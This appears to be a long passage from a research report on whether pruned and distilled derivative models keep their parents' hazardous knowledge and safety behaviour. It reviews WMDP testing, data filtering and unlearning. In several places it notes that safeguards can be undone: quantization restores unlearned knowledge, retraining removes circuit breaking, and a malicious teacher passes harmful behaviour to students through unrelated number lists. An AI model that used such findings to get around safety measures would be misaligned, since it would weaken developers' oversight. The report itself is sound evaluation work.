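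A derivative has less of an advantage over a small model trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Size alone doesn't determine how much a model knows about a given subject, as the 11-point gap between Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA shows. Capacity limits the total, and facts compete for it with code, mathematics and dozens of languages. At Allen-Zhu and Li's estimated rate, a specialist library of 100 books with 100,000 words each would contain under 7 million bits, less than a tenth of a percent of the derivative's 9-billion-bit capacity. Limited capacity therefore doesn't rule out that a small derivative keeps nearly everything its parent knew about one narrow field, including a hazardous one.

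Allen-Zhu and Li also found that mixing useful text with seven times as much worthless text cut a model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 when the model saw each fact 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 when it saw each fact 1,000 times. Rare knowledge is thus much more sensitive to the quality of the training mix than common knowledge. Quantizing the weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but quantizing them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. A developer who prunes a model and then quantizes it to 4 bits may therefore lose facts at both steps.

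### What a student memorises from its teacher

A model can also store passages of its training text word for word. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student picks up such passages from its teacher. They made the teacher by fine-tuning the 12-billion-parameter Pythia on a million short web passages. Then they trained two copies of Pythia 1.4B on the same passages, one by distillation from the teacher and one by ordinary next-token prediction. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly.

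The teacher had memorised 0.33 percent of the passages, the ordinarily trained model 0.17 percent and the distilled student 0.07 percent. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinarily trained model had not, the student reproduced only 18, or 0.9 percent. Nearly all the passages the student memorised were easy ones that both other models had memorised too. The students in the OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families also memorised less than their ordinarily trained counterparts.

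Borkar and colleagues attribute this to the training target. Ordinary training pushes a small model to give the actual next token a high probability, even in passages it can't model well. Distillation lets the student remain uncertain about such passages.

A student trained only on text the teacher generated reproduced 50 of the teacher-only passages, 2.7 times as many as the distilled student. This set-up may exaggerate the risk, because the researchers prompted the teacher with the openings of its own training passages, which it could continue from memory. Unrelated prompts would yield fewer memorised passages.

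None of these students was made by pruning the teacher. The experiments show that matching a teacher's probabilities transfers little verbatim text, but a pruned model also starts with the teacher's weights, which may retain some passages. Running the same test on a parent, the freshly pruned model and the retrained one could measure this. The parent would need public training data, as Pythia has, and Xia and colleagues have already pruned Pythia. The test would measure only verbatim recall, and a model can answer questions about a fact correctly without being able to repeat any sentence that states it.

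Shared mistakes could help trace inherited facts. Li counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to obscure questions that both got wrong. Versions of a model that share weights gave the same wrong answer on 30 to 55 percent of these questions, while models from different companies almost never did. A derivative that repeats its parent's peculiar errors has probably also inherited the surrounding knowledge, or copied it during distillation. The number of shared errors was often small, between 7 and 71 for some pairs of models, so a tester would need a long list of questions.

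### Some subjects survive better than others

Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B provides the most direct evidence that knowledge and skills survive pruning unevenly. It did better than its size predicts on GitHub code and worse on C4 web text. Xia and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they pruned the first generation of LLaMA, so it doesn't depend on one parent model. They also tried leaving the easy domains out of the pruning phase, but the imbalance remained after retraining.

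The measure was how well the model predicts text, which is only loosely related to its knowledge. Code is repetitive, and a model can predict much of it from syntax alone. Web text is full of names, dates and events that a model has either learned or not. The GitHub result may therefore show that patterns survive pruning better than scattered facts do, which would match the Ministral scores.

Within a specialist subject, a model might retain the standard form of a laboratory protocol or a computer exploit but lose the specific quantities or version numbers that make it work. Nobody has tested for this difference in derivatives, and a general knowledge score wouldn't reveal it.

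Pruning also damages abilities unevenly when no retraining follows. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) set the smallest 30 percent of individual weights to zero in twelve models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, then measured the loss on correct answers in mathematics, programming and question answering. The order of these abilities from most to least damaged differed between model families, and the size of the damage varied about a hundredfold. In the Pythia models, question answering improved at some pruning levels and got worse at others. Structured pruning followed by long retraining could have different effects, but these results give little reason to expect any one subject to be safe in every parent model.

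How often a fact appears in the training text also matters. In Li's test, model size made the most difference for moderately obscure facts. Nearly every model recalled the most common facts, and even very large models missed most of the rarest. Pruning should therefore mainly remove facts that the parent model can only just recall. How common a fact must be for a model to recall it varies by subject. Models scored about 20 points higher on the founding years of academic journals than the journals' prominence would predict, and about 31 points lower on those of towns. Li suggests this is because citations constantly repeat a journal's details, while a town's founding date may appear in a single paragraph of its Wikipedia page.

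Developers can influence what survives through the sample text they use to choose which weights to remove. Von Rad and colleagues made two pruned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with half the individual weights removed, using ordinary web text as the sample for one and mathematics and science problems for the other. Using the problems instead of web text raised the GSM8K score from 36.9 to 55 percent, with little or no drop on knowledge tests. The same approach might help preserve knowledge of a specialist subject.

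Retraining on more text from the weaker domains can then narrow the differences, as it did for Sheared-LLaMA. Repeating a small amount of text works less well than adding new text. When Cheng and colleagues distilled three Gemma models on about 200,000 tokens, going through the same small set roughly twelve times made question answering worse in all three. With nine times as much distinct text and the same total number of tokens, all three improved on the same question-answering test but still got worse on TriviaQA.

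## Testing for more hazardous knowledge than size predicts

A derivative model can get hazardous knowledge from the weights that pruning leaves in place, the teacher's predictions, or the retraining text. An evaluator needs to know which source matters because each calls for a different remedy. For example, filtering the retraining text does not remove knowledge held in the remaining weights.

The routes also interact. In pure distillation, the student learns only from the teacher's predictions, so it learns little of a fact in the retraining text unless the teacher has already learned that fact, either in its original training or through teacher correction. In ordinary retraining, the student learns directly from the text.

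### An experiment to separate the routes

An evaluator could train eight models of the same shape on the same number of tokens. The models would differ in whether they start from pruned or random weights, whether they learn by distillation or ordinary training, and whether the training text includes documents on hazardous subjects.

| Starting weights | Training | Text | Possible sources of hazardous knowledge |
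|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | Filtered | None, apart from what the filter missed |
| Random | Ordinary | Unfiltered | Text |
| Random | Distillation | Filtered | Teacher, on unrelated text only |
| Random | Distillation | Unfiltered | Teacher, on relevant text too |
| Pruned | Ordinary | Filtered | Weights |
| Pruned | Ordinary | Unfiltered | Weights and text |
| Pruned | Distillation | Filtered | Weights, and teacher on unrelated text |
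| Pruned | Distillation | Unfiltered | Weights, and teacher on relevant text too |

The gap between the pruned and random starts, when both get ordinary training on filtered text, measures what the weights contribute. The gap between distillation and ordinary training, when both start from random weights and use filtered text, shows whether a teacher passes on hazardous knowledge even when the text never mentions the subject. If the last row, which is closest to the usual recipe, scores well above the row before it, filtering the retraining text would help. All the distilled models need the same teacher, and any teacher correction should use filtered text. Otherwise, the effect of hazardous text (the third route) would be mixed into the measured effect of the teacher (the second).

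None of the eight models shows what score to expect from a model of this size. A model that starts from random weights learns little about any subject from 50 billion tokens, so a derivative would easily outscore it. The experiment therefore needs a ninth model of the same size, trained from scratch for much longer on unfiltered text. Comparing the derivative with this ninth model shows whether the derivative has excess hazardous knowledge, and the other eight help explain where the excess came from.

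Suitable materials already exist. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text, and released the models, data and filtering code. If an evaluator pruned their unfiltered model to 3.5 billion parameters and trained each of the eight models on 50 billion tokens, the training would take about 1.1 × 10²² operations by the usual rule. Training the ninth model on 550 billion tokens would take another 1.2 × 10²², bringing the total to about what it took to train one of the original 6.9B models. The main weakness is that this parent has rather little hazardous knowledge to pass on, as its scores below show.

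No published experiment seems to have combined this design with a hazard test, but some have covered parts of it. Kim and colleagues converted DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, into dense models and distilled each on 0.3 billion tokens. The best averaged 42.4 percent on five general tests, compared with 30.3 when starting from random weights. Copying the teacher's attention blocks but starting the feed-forward blocks from random weights also gave 30.3, so the gain depended on the inherited feed-forward weights. But the best model scored only 28.7 on MMLU, close to guessing, and the result is weak evidence about specialist knowledge. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reports that pruning Llama 3.2 1B and retraining it produced a specialised Python model much more efficiently than ordinary training or distillation from random weights.

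*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) gives some evidence about the weights alone. It reports that removing attention heads from GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models reduced the number of training passages the models could repeat word for word. These are old, small models, and the result covers only verbatim recall.

### What the WMDP test measures

The most common public test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, plus a set on cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing at random scores 25 percent on average. The questions cover knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but not directly dangerous.

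While preparing the test, its developers removed 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information, and later used them to check the public ones. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after a procedure meant to remove hazardous knowledge. This supports using the public questions as a proxy, but two models are a small sample.

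A high score doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test doesn't measure whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation or could use its knowledge in a multi-step task. The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) cites a baseline of 60.5 percent on biology and 43.3 percent on chemistry, set by two experts working without references. All 18 models the laboratory tested, including some with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored higher on both.

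Developers' verbal summaries don't help much either. The Beam report calls the model's chemistry capabilities "limited," though the model scored 62.4 percent, 19 points above the experts. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the models' knowledge of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as low, based partly on internal questions that outsiders can't use. On WMDP's biology questions, Gemma 3 4B scores about as well as the experts.

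#### Guessing from the options

Some of the questions are too easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on biology. Three models that were given the options without the questions scored between 50 and 55 percent, and all three got 405 questions right this way. Removing those leaves 868 "robust" questions.

O'Brien and colleagues made a second version that hides the options from the model. For each of 1,076 suitable questions, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer, adjusted it for the answer's length, and took the answer with the highest result as the model's choice.

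| Model | All questions | Robust questions | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 72.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered 6.9B | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 |

Gemma 3 4B leads the last model by 8 points on the full test, but the lead disappears when the answer options are hidden. Multiple-choice scores need particular care in tests of derivative models, because distillation can raise them without improving open recall.

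Giving every model the same practice can show whether a low score comes from unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format. O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice examples, with biology research screened out. Both gained about 2 points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format didn't cause the filtered model's lower score.

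Scores can also rise without any gain in true knowledge. When the same team trained filtered models on deliberately false biology text, the models often did better on the hazard tests. The team suspects that biology-style text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

#### Recognising an answer and producing it

Pruning can affect a model's ability to produce an answer differently from its ability to pick one from a list. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) set half the individual weights in Qwen3-8B to zero and asked it the same questions in open and multiple-choice form, in several languages. Of the questions the original model had answered correctly in both forms, the pruned model answered 12 percent in English and 39 percent in Swahili correctly only when given the options.

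After pruning, the model could often still produce correct answers that were no longer its most likely output. Across all languages, the share of questions it answered correctly with its single most likely output fell from 46.9 to 37.8 percent. When Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and counted the question as correct if any of them was right, the share fell only from 57.0 to 56.3 percent. They did not retrain the pruned model, so a finished derivative may behave differently. Still, multiple-choice scores can overstate how readily a pruned model produces correct answers, while a single open answer can understate the knowledge it retains. A hazard test should include both formats and several samples for each open question.

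### How large a difference must be

A score on 1,273 questions has some random error, because another set of similar questions would give a slightly different result. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, the standard error of its score on n questions is:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a model that scores 60 percent on the 1,273 biology questions, the standard error is √(0.24 / 1,273), or 1.37 points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is √2 times as large, or 1.94 points, if their errors are independent. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent threshold, so two models must differ by about 3.8 points before the evaluator can rule out chance at that level.

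A true difference of 4 points would pass this threshold only about half the time. The true difference must be about 5.4 points to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. With fewer questions, the threshold rises to 4.6 points for the 868 robust biology questions and 6.7 points for the 408 chemistry questions, again assuming 60 percent accuracy.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 95 percent intervals for single scores, and these intervals agree with this formula. They are about 2 points either way on biology and 4 to 5 on chemistry. Llama 4 Maverick scored 76.5 on chemistry and gpt-oss-120B scored 73.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

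An evaluator who has each model's answer to every question can detect smaller differences. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between their scores. If d is the share of questions that exactly one model answers correctly, the standard error of a small difference is about √(d / n) for n questions. For two unrelated models that each score 60 percent, d would be 48 percent, which gives the same 1.94 points as before. For a derivative and a closely related model, d might be only 20 percent, which would reduce the standard error to 1.25 points and the threshold to about 2.5. Testers should therefore publish answers to individual questions as well as totals, or at least share them with other evaluators.

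These formulas account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. Retraining a model with a different random seed might also change its score, so the most important models in the experiment would need repeat training runs.

### Published scores and the size-predicted score

A few searches of research papers found no WMDP scores for Minitron, Llama-Nemotron, Ministral 3 or Llama 3.2, though model cards or other sources may contain some. Without these scores, nobody can calculate how far these derivatives exceed the scores expected for their size. Scores are available for their parents and for possible comparison models. All the models in the next table are post-trained.

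| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Derivatives made from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64.6 | | |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9 | | |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66.4 | | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.5 | 53.7 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6 | 53.2 | Llama-3.1-Minitron, Llama 3.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 77.0 | 54.7 | |
| Phi-4 14B | 75.8 | | |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.2 | | |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 79.4 | 65.0 | Ministral 3 |
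| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.7 | 59.8 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.6 | 64.5 | Llama-Nemotron Super |
| gpt-oss-120B | 86.3 | 73.3 | gpt-oss-puzzle, HyperNova |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.1 | 69.4 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra |

Most of these scores come from Shanghai AI Lab. O'Brien and colleagues tested Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, and the gpt-oss scores are from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) report the scores for Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 14B and Phi-4 in *Mark, Don't Erase*. Three of these teams tested Llama 3.1 8B on biology and got 71.6, 71.8 and 72.4, so the biology scores seem reasonably comparable.

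Scores differ a lot between families at the same size. The four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters range from 66.4 to 77.0 on biology, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With so few comparison models, a new model of that size could score about 16 points above or below their average without being unusual. Even with 20 models and the same spread, the margin would be about 9 points. This uncertainty is much larger than the sampling error, so comparing a derivative with unrelated models would reveal only a very large excess.

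A tighter test compares a derivative with a hypothetical smaller sibling of its parent, trained from scratch by the same developer. The Qwen2.5 scores give a rough idea of how much lower than the parent such a sibling would score. Interpolating between them on a logarithmic scale of size suggests that going from 8 to 4.5 billion parameters lowers the biology score by about 3.7 points. Subtracting the estimated drop from the parent's score gives the size-predicted score. The last column of the next table shows how far a derivative would exceed that prediction if it matched its parent's score exactly.

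| Derivative | Parent's score | Estimated size-predicted score | Excess if nothing is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4.5B | 71.6 | 67.9 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.6 | 65.9 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6 | 60.0 | 11.6 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 79.4 | 78.4 | 1.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 79.4 | 74.1 | 5.3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79.4 | 68.0 | 11.4 |

These figures are calculated from one other family's scores, and the one for Llama 3.2 1B extrapolates slightly beyond them. They still suggest that Ministral 3 3B and Llama 3.2 1B are much better candidates for WMDP testing than Llama-3.1-Minitron and Ministral 3 14B. Even if Llama-3.1-Minitron had kept all of its parent's hazardous knowledge, its excess would barely reach the threshold for ruling out chance, and Ministral 3 14B's would fall well short. A test of either could therefore find no significant excess despite full retention.

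#### Comparison models from the same period

As with general exams, comparing a derivative with an old model can make the derivative look unusually knowledgeable. For example, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Nova 2.0 Lite scored 71 percent on chemistry, compared with 63 percent for the older and nominally larger Nova 1.0 Pro. Both scored 82 percent on biology.

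Some of this improvement may come from better reasoning. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, Qwen3 8B gained 7.1 points on chemistry but only 1.6 on biology when it reasoned before answering. Evaluators should therefore compare models that come from the same period and use the same reasoning setting.

The evidence for a trend in biology scores is weaker. Qwen3 8B, without reasoning, scored 3.5 points higher than Qwen2.5 7B, which came out about seven months earlier. Qwen3's slightly larger size accounts for perhaps 1 point, and the rest could be chance. But MMLU scores at a fixed size have risen by about 0.6 points a month, and WMDP has the same multiple-choice format, so models of the same size released a year apart could plausibly differ by several points on WMDP. That is enough to create or hide an excess of the size shown in the table. If a derivative came out long after its parent, the evaluator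 should use comparison models from both dates.

#### What general tests can and can't stand in for

In *Ministral 3*, the 3B model's trivia score fell between those of two other companies' 4B models. If its hazardous knowledge followed the same pattern, it would not have much more than ordinary small models do. This inference could be badly wrong, because models with similar general scores can differ by about 10 points on tests of hazardous knowledge. Two of O'Brien and colleagues' models, with the same size and design, scored 45.7 and 44.7 on MMLU but 43.6 and 33.9 on the robust WMDP questions, because the second had trained on filtered text.

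### Refusal and ignorance

A model that refuses to answer a test question scores nothing for it, even if it knows the answer. Lee, Han and Yun show how misleading this can be with several versions of Qwen2.5 14B. They trained one version simply to refuse hazardous questions. They trained another with a method they call token inoculation, which uses correct answers when a special marker is present and refusals when it is absent. They made another with RMU, an unlearning method that tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model by disrupting its internal activity on hazardous text.

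| Version | Multiple choice, correct | Open question, correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 42.7 | 0.5 | 56.7 |
| Trained to refuse | 1.9 | 2.0 | 94.7 | 3.4 |
| Token inoculation | 17.9 | 5.3 | 87.9 | 6.8 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 91.2 |

The inoculated model seems to know less than the RMU model when judged only by correct answers, even though its training deliberately included the answers. A model that lacked the knowledge would score around 25 percent on the multiple-choice questions by guessing. The inoculated model scores below that, and a much lower score suggests refusals or some other problem with the answers.

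Evaluators can largely avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the four options, as the Beam evaluation did, so that the model never has to write an answer. For open questions, they should count refusals separately from wrong answers, and examine the wrong answers too. When Lee, Han and Yun had language models judge the responses, at least one judge found actionable hazardous detail in 13.8 percent of those from the RMU version and 45.0 percent of those from the original.

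Ordinary post-trained models rarely refuse WMDP questions. In the Code World Model evaluation, gpt-oss-120B refused 0.6 percent of the biology questions and 1.7 percent of the chemistry questions, and the other models refused none. According to Shanghai AI Lab, Llama 3.1 8B refused every question in an openly harmful biology set but still scored 71.6 on WMDP biology, so its refusals weren't due to ignorance.

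### Parents trained on filtered data

A developer can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a parent model by filtering its training data. O'Brien and colleagues listed 6,178 biological terms and flagged every document that contained at least two. Their strong filter removed all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the pretraining text. A weaker version used a classifier to restore some harmless documents for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens.

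| Training text | All biology questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 33.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 34.7 |

With the options hidden, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Their general abilities were nearly unchanged.

The filtered models also stayed fairly resistant when the team trained them on up to 305 million tokens of hazard-related scientific papers. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text left their scores unchanged. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of hazardous text. Retraining after pruning involves far more ordinary training than this, so the smaller model probably wouldn't keep such a safeguard unless the developer applied it again.

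A derivative of a filtered parent starts with little hazardous knowledge and can learn little of it from its parent, but it can still acquire some from the retraining text. If 8 percent of an unfiltered 94-billion-token retraining run matched the blocklist, the run would include about 8 billion flagged tokens, roughly 26 times as many as in the resistance test. Most would probably be ordinary biology, because the blocklist is broad. The derivative could learn from this text directly with ordinary training, but it would learn much less with pure distillation from the filtered parent, unless teacher correction had used the same unfiltered text. To preserve the benefit of a filtered parent, a developer should filter the text for both teacher correction and retraining.

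Filtering limits the knowledge a model stores, but the model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models performed well on hazard-related questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A low score without such passages therefore doesn't show how a derivative would perform with a search tool.

### Parents with unlearned knowledge

Unlearning takes less compute than training a new parent on filtered text, but it often hides knowledge without removing it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects a student, using small models and harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. In one experiment, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to remove. The teacher was a model of the same design that had been trained only on English.

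They distilled this teacher into two students, one starting from random weights and the other from the bilingual model's weights. Both learned to imitate the teacher almost perfectly. When the team then trained them on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the other, which learned about as slowly as the teacher. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the knowledge to remove. So a student's weights can retain knowledge even when its outputs match those of a teacher that never had it. Measuring how fast the student relearns reveals this retained knowledge, which an ordinary test score would miss.

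The team then replaced the ideal teacher with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Distilling these into random weights again made the removed knowledge harder to relearn. To save compute, they also tried a partial reset, which damages the unlearned model's weights before distillation:

θ_new = (1 − α)·θ + α·β·N

θ stands for the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how far the weights move from their old values. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more distillation to restore the model's other abilities.

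Lee, Foote and colleagues also applied the method to Gemma 2 2B and tested the result on WMDP. With α at 0.25 and β at 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter, the model became more resistant to relearning in both biology and cybersecurity. Its MMLU score fell by 4.88 percent on average. They think this was because the distillation run was short, using only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining.

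A pruned derivative falls between their two students. It has lost many of its parent's weights, but the rest begin retraining with their old values. These experiments didn't include pruning, so it is unknown whether pruning removes enough to have the same effect as a partial reset. Until someone tests this, evaluators should assume that a derivative of an unlearned parent may still hold the hidden knowledge. They should also check whether the teacher was the parent's original version, from before unlearning, because distillation could then teach the knowledge again.

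Quantization can also bring back unlearned knowledge. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, applied six unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B and then stored the weights in 4 bits. Where a method had substantially lowered WMDP biology scores, quantization restored some of the lost accuracy. The paper gives different figures for this recovery in different places, from about 3 to 7 points. Quantization did not undo the effects of other methods, but those methods had hardly changed the model.

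This happens because these methods typically change each weight by only around a millionth. Values in the 4-bit format are at least 0.0008 apart, so rounding usually returns a weight to the value it would have had without unlearning. Sadhu and colleagues avoided this by concentrating larger changes in about 3 percent of the weights. With their method, quantization lowered the WMDP score by a further 4 points.

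Structured pruning doesn't round the weights it keeps, so small changes from unlearning remain in them. Pruning could still weaken unlearning by removing components that suppress hazardous knowledge, but these experiments don't test that. Testing a full-precision derivative may miss hazardous knowledge that returns once the developer quantizes the model, so evaluators should test every version the developer releases.

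## Deciding whether the parent's safety assessment covers the derivative

Thorough hazard tests take a lot of expert time. In an uplift study, for example, volunteers plan a harmful task with and without a model's help, and specialists grade the plans. A laboratory that derives three small models from one parent may argue that it doesn't need to repeat the study for each of them, because a smaller derivative can't do anything dangerous that the parent couldn't.

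This argument assumes that the derivative is no better than its parent at any task relevant to the hazard. It also assumes that making the model cheaper to run does not let people do more harm with the same abilities, and that any safeguards the parent's assessment relied on still work in the derivative.

### Where developers rely on the argument

Meta makes this argument openly in *Llama 3.2 1B*, a model card that also covers the 3B model. Meta tested Llama 3.1 70B and 405B for chemical and biological weapons uplift, and decided that the results also apply to the 1B and 3B models because these are smaller and less capable. It extends the results of its cyberattack tests on the 405B model to the smaller models in the same way.

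The 405B model was neither the parent nor a teacher of the two small models, so Meta is arguing from their rank within the Llama family. For hazardous knowledge, the argument is strong because the 405B model scores far higher than the 8B parent on WMDP biology. The small models could have kept all of their parent's hazardous knowledge and still had much less than the model Meta tested. Meta is more cautious about behaviour. In the same card, it warns that systems built on smaller models will strike a different balance between safety and helpfulness, and it leaves developers to check that their own system is safe enough.

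Nvidia's model card for the width-pruned Llama-3.1-Minitron warns of toxic and biased output, and Mistral's model cards for Ministral 3 mostly list capability benchmarks and recommended settings. Neither company appears to have published weapons-related safety tests for these models. They may have run some privately, or relied on the same argument as Meta without stating it.

The European Union's voluntary code for AI developers contains a more formal version. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already had a full assessment. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference in the model's design, tendencies, uses or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.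 A company whose model qualifies can skip independent outside evaluation (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*) and need not publish summaries of its safety reports (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

Many derivatives would meet the benchmark condition, but the other condition is harder to meet because pruning changes the model's design, makes new uses possible and may weaken the safeguards.

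### New training and cheaper hardware

A derivative can outperform its parent in areas that the retraining covered, as Ministral 3 14B did in competition mathematics. If a developer adds training on software exploits or laboratory biology, the parent's assessment is a poor guide to the derivative's abilities in those subjects, even if the derivative is much smaller.

The derivative also needs much less hardware. At 16 bits per weight, a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, more than ten H100 GPUs can hold. A 4-billion-parameter derivative takes up 8 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop, and only 2 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. People without the hardware for the parent can already rent GPUs or use a hosted copy. But a hosting company can monitor its users and cut them off, which it can't do when someone runs the derivative on their own laptop.

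The derivative also takes about a hundredth of the compute per token, so a user with a fixed budget can make many more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the parent succeeds 30 percent of the time at some task and the derivative only 2 percent. With the compute the parent uses for one attempt, the derivative can make about 100 attempts of the same length, and its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. The calculation also assumes that the user can easily recognise a success. This is often true in programming, where a computer can check the result, but much less often in biology, where each failed attempt might take weeks of laboratory work.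 The parent's cyber assessment is therefore harder to apply to the derivative than its biological one.

### Safety behaviour after compression

Von Rad and colleagues also tested whether compressed models that keep their abilities keep their safety behaviour. They used 17 combinations of compression method and model, nine based on Llama 3.1 8B and eight on Qwen2.5 7B. They scored each compressed model on performance and six kinds of reliability as a percentage of its parent's score, using 30 datasets for reliability. They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when the models rank in the same order on two measures and around 0 when the orders are unrelated.

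Truthfulness, robustness and ethics had correlations of 0.73 to 0.90 with retained performance, while safety had a correlation of −0.04. The correlations for fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were weak and could be due to chance.

After quantization with GPTQ, Llama 3.1 8B kept 99.9 percent of its score on knowledge tests but only 84.4 percent of its safety score. A developer who looked only at the knowledge tests would have missed the drop in safety.

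| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.9 | 84.4 | 92.2 |
| Minitron, width-pruned | 95.1 | 84.2 | 69.9 |
| Minitron, depth-pruned | 92.3 | 86.4 | 62.0 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights zero | 85.5 | 100.9 | 82.0 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 pattern | 67.7 | 99.1 | 94.8 |

The last row suggests a problem with the safety score. That model scored 28 percent on MMLU, barely better than guessing, yet kept 99 percent of its parent's safety score. The safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), refusal of harmful requests, and willingness to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. A badly damaged model may do well on the first two because it can't write a useful harmful answer. If so, incompetence raises some models' scores while weaker refusals lower others, and the two effects could cancel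 out to produce a correlation near zero.

The automatic judge is another weakness. Von Rad and colleagues found that its verdicts matched human ones 91 percent of the time overall but only 61.5 percent of the time on jailbreaks, where unusual formatting caused errors. They advise caution about the absolute jailbreak rates but consider comparisons between models less affected. That is reasonable unless compression makes the formatting more unusual.

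Seventeen combinations are also too few for a precise estimate. The approximate 95 percent interval runs from −0.5 to 0.45, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. Only three of the 17 models were pruned and distilled, and the two Minitron models' apparent lack of post-training may explain their lower scores. These results don't establish that pruning makes models unsafe, but they give good reason to test safety behaviour directly, since a high capability score gives little assurance about it.

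How much a change in refusals matters depends on how the developer assessed the parent. If the parent gave no dangerous help even with its refusals removed, a derivative that refuses less often doesn't undermine that finding. If the parent passed only because it refused, the assessment doesn't carry over to the derivative. Such an assessment was already weak for a model with open weights, since anyone can fine-tune the refusals away.

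### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A derivative might also pick up tendencies from its teacher that nobody can see in the retraining text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) report this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. In one experiment, they instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, had it produce lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on only those numbers. The copy then named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from about 12 percent before fine-tuning.

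The effect also occurred with harmful traits. When the teacher had become malicious after training on insecure code, students trained on its filtered number lists gave harmful answers to almost 10 percent of ordinary open-ended questions, while students of normal teachers almost never did. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

Cloud and colleagues proved a simple version of this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights θ₀, and further training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any piece of text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d, where J is the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

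Δ = η · Jᵀ · J · d

Here η is the learning rate. To see whether the student moves in the same direction as the teacher did, multiply the two changes together:

d · Δ = η · ‖J · d‖² ≥ 0

Copying the teacher's outputs on any subject never moves the student away from the teacher's overall change, and usually moves it closer. This holds only for small steps when both models start from the same weights.

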